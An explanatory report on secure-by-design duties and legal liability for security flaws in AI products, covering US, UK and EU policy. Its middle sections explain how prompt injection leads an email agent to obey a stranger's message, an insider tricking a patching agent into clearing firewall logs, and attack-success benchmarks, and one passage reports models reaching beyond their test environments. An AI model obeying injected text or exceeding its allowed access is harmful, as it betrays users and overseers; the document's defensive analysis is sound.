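# Secure-by-design duties and legal liability for security flaws in AI products

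## Who pays for insecure software, and what US officials proposed in 2023

Secure-by-design duties and liability for security flaws are two ways the law can hold companies responsible for the security of what they sell. Secure by design means that the maker builds security in from the start instead of leaving it to the customer. Liability rules determine who bears the loss when an attacker exploits a flaw. Lawyers and engineers developed both ideas for ordinary software, long before companies sold AI assistants that a malicious document might trick into forwarding private email. The ideas have since passed to AI vendors, the companies that develop or sell an AI model or a product built on one. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that the usual definition of software, all the code that runs on a computer, includes statistical AI models, so a liability rule for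 software would also apply to AI developers.

Much of the public debate confuses secure-by-design duties with legal liability. A secure-by-design duty governs how a company builds its product and applies before anything goes wrong. For example, a law might forbid default passwords, and a regulator could then fine a vendor that ships them even if no attacker ever noticed. Liability applies after harm occurs, when an injured customer sues and a court orders compensation. Either can exist without the other. US law requires companies to build securely only in some areas, and it imposes almost no duty to pay for purely financial losses.

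### Why a harmed customer rarely recovers

Someone who sues a company outside contract relies on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, usually claiming negligence or product liability. Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the level of precaution the law expects), and thereby caused a loss for which the law gives compensation. Under strict liability, the company is liable for the harm however careful it was. A product liability claim must show a defect, meaning that the product lacked the safety the law's test requires.

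Suppose a wholesaler processes its orders with a vendor's program, and criminals use a flaw in the program to lock the wholesaler's records and demand a ransom. The wholesaler loses two weeks of trade and wants the vendor to pay for the loss.

Virtually all software licences contain clauses that free the vendor from liability, according to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*. These clauses typically disclaim the implied warranties that the law would otherwise read into a sale, disclaim liability in tort, or cap damages. Courts could strike them out as unconscionable, but Musser finds that they routinely enforce them, even in contracts that the customer could only take or leave. The software industry argues that customers can negotiate better terms. Experts who spoke to The Record rejected this because few companies have any leverage over a software giant, and few know enough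 about security to make demands. A vendor that expressly promised security could be sued for breach of contract, so vendors have good reason not to promise it. Users of free software have even less protection because courts will not hold a provider liable in contract where the user gave nothing in return, according to The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*.

If the licence had a gap, the wholesaler would still face the economic loss rule, a US doctrine that generally bars negligence and product liability claims for purely financial loss. Musser separates two reasons courts give for the rule. Between strangers, courts worry that liability would have no limit, so a moment's oversight could bankrupt even a rich company. In 2017, for example, Russian state hackers hid the NotPetya malware in a Ukrainian company's accounting program. The attack caused about $10 billion in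 losses, many of them to businesses that had never used the program. Between parties to a contract, courts reason that the two sides should bargain over remedies in advance and not ask a court to improve the deal later. The rule therefore generally leaves the customer with only its contract, where the vendor has already disclaimed liability and courts enforce the disclaimer.

The rule does not bar claims over physical injury. US courts have let cases proceed over a heart monitor whose software error burned a patient's heart, and over a computer chip that stalled a truck in an open intersection. Most freestanding software, though, controls no machinery. It can expose or delete data or shut down a computer, all of which count as economic harm. The rule also varies by state, so the wholesaler's prospects depend partly on where it is. In litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target, a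 federal judge reviewed the law of eleven states and concluded, at an early stage of the case, that in six of them the rule did not on its face bar the claims.

Even in a state with favourable law, and with a badly drafted licence, a plaintiff still has to prove negligence, and no settled standard tells a court what careful software development looks like. Jim Dempsey of Stanford University told The Record that experts disagree about how to define a reasonably secure product, and the technology changes fast enough that a fixed definition might soon be wrong. A flaw alone is weak evidence of negligence, since any sizeable program has some. A strict product liability claim would not require proof of negligence, but courts have split on whether software is a "product" at all, and Congress would probably have to settle the question by statute.

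Causation is harder to establish in a security case than in most others, because a criminal did the damage. Courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, outside special relationships such as that of landlord and tenant. Musser adds that it would be odd to make a vendor guard against financial loss caused by criminals when the vendor has no duty to avoid carelessly causing the same loss itself. The law professors Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig, in a passage that Lawfare's *Bad Code* reproduces, complained that the industry blames sophisticated criminals and careless users and overlooks its own poor testing and design. But a vendor may be right to blame the user in a given case. If the attackers used a stolen password, or a flaw that the user had neglected to patch for a year, the link between the vendor's conduct and the loss is weak.

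The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, have both penalised companies after major breaches. The limits of their powers are uncertain. An appeals court accepted in 2015 that some inadequate security may be an unfair practice. In 2024 a judge in the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds allowed a claim over misleading statements about security, but rejected the agency's argument that existing statutes impose substantive security requirements. Musser describes this enforcement as sporadic, and none of it compensates anyone, so the wholesaler or its insurer still pays.

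### Strategic Objective 3.3 and its follow-up

Proposals to change this go back decades. In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2019, recommended a law making the final assemblers of software, hardware and firmware liable for damage from incidents that exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities. Roughly 80% of the commission's 82 recommendations have since taken effect, according to The Record, but this one has not.

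The Biden administration took up a broader form of the idea in Strategic Objective 3.3 of the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (March 2023). The administration argued that markets often reward companies that ship vulnerable products, and that vendors have less reason to test before release or follow secure-by-design principles because they can "fully disclaim liability by contract". It said it would work with Congress and the private sector on legislation with three elements.

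The legislation should stop manufacturers and software publishers "with market power" from fully disclaiming liability by contract. This wording would presumably let small vendors keep disclaiming liability, and it might let large ones cap their damages, though not exclude them altogether.

The legislation should also set higher standards of care for software in "specific high-risk scenarios". The strategy does not list these scenarios, but the administration did say that software companies owe a duty of care to consumers, businesses and critical infrastructure providers.

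The third element was a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for vendors that "securely develop and maintain" their products. The criteria would draw on current best practice, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and would change as tools improved. In *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift*, the law firm Pillsbury expected the safe harbour to create de facto security standards that courts would enforce, with a greater risk of claims for companies that did not meet them. Vendors would not have to follow the framework, but the threat of paying for harm would give them a strong reason to.

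The scheme was based on fault, as in negligence, rather than on strict liability. Companies would be liable if they failed to take "reasonable precautions", and the drafters conceded that even the most advanced security programme cannot prevent every vulnerability. They also wanted to spare end users and open-source developers whose components are used in someone else's commercial product. The objective's text omits the economic loss rule. This is a serious gap, because in many states a statute that voided the wholesaler's licence terms but left the rule in place would have done little to help the wholesaler.

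The follow-up was mostly consultation. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan*, published in July 2023, gave the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the president's cybersecurity policy office, until the end of March 2024 to hold a legal symposium exploring approaches to a liability framework. Other items under the same objective addressed how companies build and maintain software, through wider use of software bills of materials, which list a program's components, and support for coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities.

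ONCD held the symposium on 27 March 2024. According to the White House's *ONCD Aims to Incentivize Secure Coding Practices to Protect All Software Users* (2024), law professors and think-tank experts discussed how to enforce a standard of care and keep it up to date, how a safe harbour might work, and how to limit the disclaimers in licences. In May the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024) gave ONCD a further task with almost the same title, which included workshops for business, academia and civil society and had a deadline of March 2025. Legal experts and officials already differed on method. Nick Leiserson of ONCD told The Record that the experts had urged liability through tort, while officials were considering "a more regulatory approach", at least for setting the standard of care.

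The strategy did not lead to a bill. In August 2024 the national cyber director, Harry Coker, said that his office was developing a proposal (Mitchell 2024, *National Cyber Director Coker teases upcoming software liability proposal*). In January 2025, days before the administration left office, he said that a range of detailed options was ready for its successor and for Congress, but then told reporters that the office was still finalising them (Federal News Network, *WH national cyber director finalizing software liability proposals*). Coker also said that some companies want a measure of software liability because they depend on other firms' code and take the blame when it fails. Late in 2025 Musser found no sign of particular interest from the Trump administration. Congress has not passed a software liability law, so the wholesaler's position has not changed since before the strategy.

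### CISA's Secure by Design campaign

While ONCD worked on liability, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks, tried to change how companies build software. It had no general power to compel software makers, so it relied on persuasion. CISA published the principles of its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 and an expanded version in October. Security Magazine lists the three principles in its report on a related pledge for makers of school software: take ownership of customers' security outcomes, embrace "radical transparency and accountability", and have company leaders make security a priority.

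In August 2023, between the two versions, the agency applied the idea to AI. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring wrote for CISA that AI is a type of software and that its makers have the same obligations as other software makers. They wrote that an AI product should be secure out of the box, with little configuration or extra cost, and that its maker should attend to its security from design to retirement. Many of their requests were for routine engineering. Systems that load model files should guard against malicious code hidden in the files. Flaws in AI products should get public identifiers, as flaws in other software do, and bills of materials should include models and their data.

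Lai and Spring also conceded that some problems would remain after these measures. An attacker can craft an input that makes a model misclassify what it sees, causing a car to drive incorrectly or a security camera to miss an object. They called such attacks conceptually similar to familiar failures to check a program's input, but different in practice. They argued for starting with ordinary security because these problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Until then, an attacker can change a model's output just as well by breaking into the server that runs it. This order of priorities is sensible, but it leaves open what a vendor should do about a weakness in the model itself that no routine practice removes.

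The campaign's most concrete product was a voluntary pledge for makers of business software, which CISA launched in May 2024 with 68 signers. They undertook to show measurable progress on seven goals within a year. As Security Magazine's *CISA announces Secure by Design pledges from leading tech providers* and ExecutiveGov's *68 Software Companies Sign CISA's Secure by Design Pledge; Jen Easterly Quoted* set them out, companies were to

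- extend multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password;
- reduce default passwords;
- reduce one or more whole classes of vulnerability;
- get more customers to install security patches;
- publish a policy that authorises outsiders to test their products and report flaws.

The other two goals were to publish fuller records of vulnerabilities and to help customers gather evidence of an intrusion. None of the seven goals is specific to AI models.

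Signers promise only a "good-faith effort", according to CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, and CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* lets them decide how to meet each goal and how to demonstrate it. A company may begin with a few products and publish a plan for the others. The pledge gives customers no new right to compensation. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* at one point showed 267 companies, and the count had reached 367 by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

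Evidence of the pledge's results is limited. The progress reports that CISA links to are the companies' own, and CISA states that it does not endorse the firms or products in them. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the agency's August 2026 review of vulnerabilities in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Most compromises in that period were the work of opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known holes rather than using advanced techniques. Of the entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, 41.5% belonged to types of weakness that have appeared in an annual list of the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Developers have long known how to avoid these weaknesses, so CISA attributed their persistence to company culture and weak adoption of secure by design. The figures do not separate signers from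 other companies, so they are a poor test of the pledge, but they show that three years of urging had not removed these well-understood errors.

The campaign continued in 2026 without the people who had built it. In the August review, CISA again pressed software makers to eliminate whole classes of flaw and to publish plans for those that remain. The pledge stayed open and voluntary. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who had led the campaign and helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign the pledge, started their own software safety organisation outside the agency in November.

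## Whether AI products can be made secure by design

CISA treats AI as software like any other. Whether that is right depends on how well the methods that secure ordinary programs work on a trained model. Engineers, lawyers and officials discussed this in July 2022, a year before CISA's post on AI, at a workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser et al., 2023) sets out the group's conclusions. Jonathan Spring co-wrote both that paper and the later CISA post. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make an AI model misbehave, through its inputs or its training data, and of defences against them.

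The report records expert opinion and contains no experiments. Most participants backed its recommendations, though individual authors did not necessarily agree with every one.

### How AI flaws differ from ordinary bugs

It is often unclear what counts as a flaw in a model. One definition of a vulnerability is conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. A face recognition system may fail because someone has subtly altered a photograph, which looks like an attack, or because a person is wearing sunglasses. No clear line separates the two cases.

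AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually rewrite the faulty code. A model's weakness comes from the interaction of its training data with the training algorithm, so there may be no faulty code to rewrite. The developer may have to retrain the model, which is expensive and may not remove the weakness. Retraining may also create new weaknesses or make the model do worse on harmless inputs. If customers have adapted their own copies of the model, a fix for one copy may not work on another. Musser and colleagues therefore expected companies to leave systems running with known weaknesses and to reduce the risk by other means.

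These difficulties strengthen the case for considering security early. Many machine learning libraries prioritise speed over security by default, and a team that considers attackers only after training may be unable to undo its earlier choices. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds.

The law was also unclear, since courts had no settled standard even for ordinary software flaws. The paper suggested that the FTC might treat selling a vulnerable AI system as an unfair practice, or exaggerating its robustness as a deceptive one, but no case had yet established this. The paper also left open whether the main federal anti-hacking law covers attacks on models, because much of that law depends on unauthorised access, which many such attacks don't require.

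Most of the recommendations extend existing practice. Companies should manage security risk throughout a system's life, use established processes for reporting vulnerabilities, and share information about attacks. Agencies should explain how their powers apply to AI and set out minimum security standards, and government should provide test facilities or enable audits. The participants saw no need for a new anti-hacking law. They also declined to call for comprehensive liability legislation because they thought the law was not yet well enough understood.

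That caution reflected the evidence of 2022, when most known attacks on models came from research settings. The US government's National Vulnerability Database had only one known entry about a machine learning model. Companies have since connected language models to email, files and payment systems, where a successful attack can do much more damage.

### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system follows instructions in text that it should treat only as data. An AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text, might manage a person's email.

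1. The developer writes standing instructions, such as to help the user with correspondence.
2. The user asks for a summary of the day's messages.
3. The agent's software fetches the messages, some of them from strangers.
4. The software joins the instructions, the request and the messages into one sequence of text and passes it to the model.
5. The model generates a continuation. If a stranger's message contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may act on it as if the user had written it.

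When a model can use tools, misreading a sentence can cause harm by leading it to send an email or delete a file. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the model requests a tool in a specially structured reply, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, often without notifying the user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in 2025 the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, showed that an attacker could extract data this way without the user doing anything.

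Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can add their own commands. Parameterised queries solve this. The developer fixes the query's structure in advance and leaves slots for values. The database engine then treats whatever arrives in a slot as a value, even if it looks like a command.

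Language models have no equivalent of the slot. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 analysis for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a model only ever predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the text so far. A developer can label a passage as data and train the model to treat it as data, but no mechanism enforces this. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older kind of flaw in which an attacker tricks a program into using privileges that the attacker lacks. He argues that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. This is an engineering judgement, and a new kind of model might overturn it. Rescorla similarly wrote in July 2026 that nobody yet knows how to secure agents completely.

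SQL injection attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. Better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches from AI products. The delay supports putting legal pressure on vendors. Unlike SQL injection, however, prompt injection has no known fix that a law could require.

### Lowering the odds and limiting the damage

Vendors make a model less likely to follow injected instructions by training it to rank the developer's and user's instructions above anything in outside text, marking outside text as data, and running filters that look for suspicious content. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

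Other defences assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and they restrict what happens next. Rescorla describes this as current best practice. The simplest restriction is to give the agent fewer permissions. David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing a party's text, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could not then open the user's private files. A product can also ask a person to confirm payments, deletions and other hard-to-reverse actions. This works only while the person reads the requests, and someone who has to approve dozens a day may stop reading them.

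CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates control from data, much as parameterised queries do. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model receives the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the outside text but cannot use tools. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call. If a malicious document changes the recipient of an email, the program can block the message because the new address came from an untrusted source.

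CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, with comparable performance on the tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, however, that the plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and that some of Python's features still prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. The second model can still be fooled, so an attacker might falsify a summary even if the attack cannot trigger an action. Some tasks, such as doing whatever a client's latest email asks, are also difficult to plan before anyone has read the outside text.

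### Attack success rates in 2026

Vendors now publish measurements of how often injected instructions succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports a benchmark run by the testing company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks from public competitions across 37 scenarios. Without filters specific to prompt injection, attacks on Fable 5.1 had a 0.1% chance of success in one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison may not be exact, since some of the other models may have had extra safeguards.

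Testers have broken many published defences through adaptive testing, in which they adjust their attempts to each defence. Anthropic therefore warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and it also reports results against automated attackers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

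| Setting | Attempts | Without injection filters | With injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26%; 31 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%; 38 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios |
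| Web browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%; 10 scenarios | 0%; 0 scenarios |

The browsing test is easier in one respect, because testers reused attacks developed against an older model. Its protected version also included a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. The coding tests are unusually hard, because Gray Swan had trained the attackers on the same scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying. The attack success rate for one model ranged from 0.1% to 57% depending on the test, so a buyer can learn very little from a figure without knowing the test conditions.

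Fable 5.1 has a separate filter to stop people using it for hacking, which passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, every successful attack came through the older model, which received about 64% of requests, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The requests were not diverted at random, so this does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that the older model received. But it suggests that a safeguard against misuse had left the product more exposed to attack, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

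Vendors have made progress. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost. In the similar September test of Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14%.

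In OpenAI's tests, its models resisted attacks typed directly into a chat better than attacks hidden in outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools. In October, according to Cross, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means it failed against one in 10,000 direct attacks and about one in 35 indirect ones. Agents that read outside text face the indirect kind. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so these figures do not show whose model is safer.

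The loss of usefulness is harder to measure. A filter can reject legitimate work, and an agent can do less with each permission the vendor removes. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports an Anthropic measurement in which Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Claude Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser filters, and the tasks did not involve hacking. These filters target misuse by users, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much protection against prompt injection reduces usefulness.

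### What a legal duty could fairly demand

Security flaws in AI products fall into three classes: conventional bugs, the model's susceptibility to attack, and unsafe design of the product around the model. A law can reasonably require different things of a vendor for each class.

Conventional bugs include a website that shows one customer another's chats, or a program that runs malicious code hidden in a model file. Known security practices prevent most of them. CSET's *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* notes that AI systems are vulnerable to both traditional and new attacks, and that their developers often do not prioritize security. CISA's comparison with other software holds for these bugs, so an AI vendor has no good claim to special treatment. A duty could require the same testing, patching and safe default settings as for any other program.

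Nobody can yet remove a model's susceptibility to injected instructions. A law that required vendors to remove it would in effect ban any product that reads text from strangers, including useful ones that can do little harm. A fairer law would require vendors to reduce the risk with current methods, test against adaptive attackers, monitor products in use, and claim only what their tests support. Requiring a particular filter would be unwise because attackers may soon defeat it. Any limit on the success rate of attacks would need to specify the attacker, the number of attempts and the setting, or vendors could choose an easy test.

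Vendors could also be required to publish their results, although participants in the 2022 workshop disagreed about how much to disclose. One thought that flaws without a patch called for more secrecy, because publicity helps attackers. Another argued that users need to know about such flaws to protect themselves. Publishing overall success rates while withholding the details of working attacks would largely address both concerns.

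A legal duty could achieve most by targeting unsafe product design. An injected instruction causes serious harm only if the model follows it and the product then lets the model do something harmful. The vendor may be unable to stop the model from following the instruction, but it has a great deal of control over what the product lets the model do. A duty could require narrow permissions by default, fixed limits that the model cannot override, confirmation before irreversible actions, and logs that let an investigator trace what happened. A vendor that gave an agent access to private files, messages from strangers and an unrestricted means of sending data could not fairly blame the model alone, because the weakness is public knowledge.

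The main objection is that people buy agents because they combine these powers. An assistant that cannot act on an email from a new client is safer, but it may not be worth paying for. The duty should therefore be stricter when the possible damage is greater. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Under such a rule, a calendar assistant could have fairly wide freedom, while an agent that controls a company's payments would need hard limits or no access to outside text.

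Responsibility also depends on who sets the permissions. A deployer, an organisation that uses a vendor's product in its own work or services, may connect a cautiously designed agent to a sensitive database or turn off its confirmation prompts. Holding the vendor responsible for every such choice would be unfair. But the vendor knows more than deployers do about how the model fails, so it can still ship the product with safe settings and warn them which combinations of access are dangerous.

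## Voluntary codes and binding security rules

Governments have written down much of what they expect from vendors on security, but most of it is voluntary. The European Union is the main exception, and most of its binding duties start at the end of 2027. The United States, by contrast, has repealed its broadest secure-development rule.

### The US attestation rule and its repeal

The American rule covered companies that sold software to federal agencies. A government can set conditions as a customer without passing a new law, and the Biden administration did so after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian state hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies to collect a signed statement from each producer that it followed secure development practices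 based on NIST's framework. CISA wrote a common form for these statements. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as an attempt to standardise how agencies evaluated their software supply chain. Agencies had to obtain it before using certain third-party software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). OMB's definition of software included cloud services, so it could include an AI assistant, but the form did not cover attacks on models.

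Vendors certified their own work on a form, and nobody routinely inspected it. A company that could not sign the form could submit a plan for closing the gaps. Lying on the form was risky because a knowingly false statement to the government is a crime and can also lead to a fraud claim. Private customers gained no rights from this process.

In January 2025, four days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stronger check on vendors' statements. Vendors would have had to submit supporting evidence for CISA to review, and the government could have referred failures to the attorney general. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025 through an executive order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The form itself remained in place until January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, by OMB director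 Vought (2026), rescinded the 2022 memo and a companion policy.

Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome". He argued that it rewarded compliance over real investment in security, kept agencies from tailoring their requirements, and ignored insecure hardware. "Unproven" is fair, since the government had not shown that companies that signed the form wrote safer software. But Vought gave no evidence that the form had displaced security spending, and his point about hardware is a better reason to add a hardware rule than to drop the software one.

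After the repeal, agencies must still inventory their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may keep using the form, and they may write contracts that require a software bill of materials on request. An AI vendor could therefore face strict terms at one agency and none at another, and the consequences of a breach depend on the contract.

The June 2025 order also told NIST to continue its work on secure development by updating its framework and setting up an industry consortium to show how to apply it. Defence, homeland security and intelligence officials had to add flaws in AI software to their existing systems for tracking vulnerabilities. The order kept one purchasing rule, which called for vendors that sell consumer internet-connected devices to federal agencies to put a government security label, the Cyber Trust Mark, on those devices by January 2027. The administration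 kept most of the technical guidance but dropped the general duty to attest to following it.

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, continued this policy. The White House promised to streamline regulation and said cyber defence should not become a "costly checklist". The 2023 strategy had proposed shifting liability to software makers, but the new one only promises to "address liability". That phrase appears in a sentence about reducing compliance burdens, so it may mean protecting companies from claims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* finds no discussion of new regulations or increased liability for US companies. The White House also promised to "secure the AI technology stack", but did not say who must do what. The national cyber director had said an action plan would accompany the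 strategy, but none appeared with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

In June 2026 Trump signed a separate order on advanced AI. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks developers for a month's access to their models before release, down from three months in an earlier draft. The review is voluntary, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, was still urging the president to publish the review framework. While the framework stays confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers examine how well a product resists attack.

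### Guidance on agents and the September accord

The most detailed American advice on AI agents came in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May. Six security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it together for developers, vendors and the organisations that operate agents. The agencies treat AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity, as CISA had done in 2023, but warn that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems.

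One of their examples is an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it, even though the request came from someone outside the privileged IT group. The agencies' remedies mostly limit what a fooled agent can do:

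- give each agent its own cryptographic identity and the fewest permissions that its task needs;
- restrict it to an approved list of tools;
- stop it from changing its own privileges or writing to the logs;
- require human approval for high-stakes actions;
- make it stop and ask a person when a case is uncertain.

They also recommend filters against prompt injection, but say that input controls only partly reduce the risk. Their bluntest advice is that organisations should give agents only "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Many companies buy agents to do more than that. The advice is also in some tension with the White House's promise, two months earlier, to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending networks.

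Nobody checks whether companies follow the guidance, and ignoring it carries no penalty, but it could still matter in court. *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026), an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, predicts that it will help shape duties of care. A judge might well ask why a vendor ignored public warnings from CISA and the National Security Agency. But the guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, many of them open-ended, so almost any vendor could show that it had followed some, even if a claimant could almost always find one that the vendor had missed.

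President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones. These companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

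The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments, which explains its emphasis on models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Its four layers address only indirectly, if at all, the different problem of a customer's email agent obeying a malicious message. The accord also does not bind the many other companies that build products on the signatories' models.

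External audits would be a real improvement on CISA's pledge, which relies on companies to report on themselves. But each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

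### The United Kingdom's voluntary code

British officials have also relied on voluntary measures, but theirs deal more directly with attacks on AI products. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed but no agency enforces. The guidelines are for companies that provide AI systems, including those that build on another company's model, and cover design, development, deployment and operation. In them, the NCSC and CISA ask providers to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain.

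The government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, is more specific. Its 13 principles cover the life of an AI system from design to the disposal of data and models. It divides the work between developers, the operators of AI systems and those who control the data. Developers must assess threats, document their models and prompts, and run security tests before release and again after a major update. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to adopt it.

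The government gave two main reasons for writing a separate code for AI and offering it to a standards body. AI has risks that general software guidance does not fully address, such as poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection. Officials also wanted a common baseline that could become an international standard, which suits an industry that sells the same models in many countries. A voluntary code also fit Britain's light approach to AI regulation. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026. If a customer writes the standard into a contract, a vendor that fails to meet it would be in breach of that contract.

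Britain has turned a voluntary security code into law before. In 2018 it published a code for makers of internet-connected consumer devices, and ETSI developed that code into a standard. Too few manufacturers followed it, so Parliament made three of its main requirements compulsory. Since April 2024, manufacturers may not ship these devices with universal default passwords, and they must give the public a way to report security flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

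The AI code has not yet taken that route. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, covers essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would bind some AI companies in those groups, but it contains no general duty to build AI products securely.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes the broadest secure-by-design duty of any law discussed here. It applies to manufacturers that sell hardware or software in the EU if the product connects to a device or network. Importers and distributors have lighter duties. The Act largely exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and it excludes some products with their own safety laws, such as cars and medical devices.

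Manufacturers must assess a product's risks and then build in an "appropriate" level of security. The Act's essential requirements include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, a small attack surface, logging, and limits on the damage from an incident. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must list the product's main software components, test it regularly, fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates.

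Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty covers products that were already on the market. The other main duties start in December 2027.

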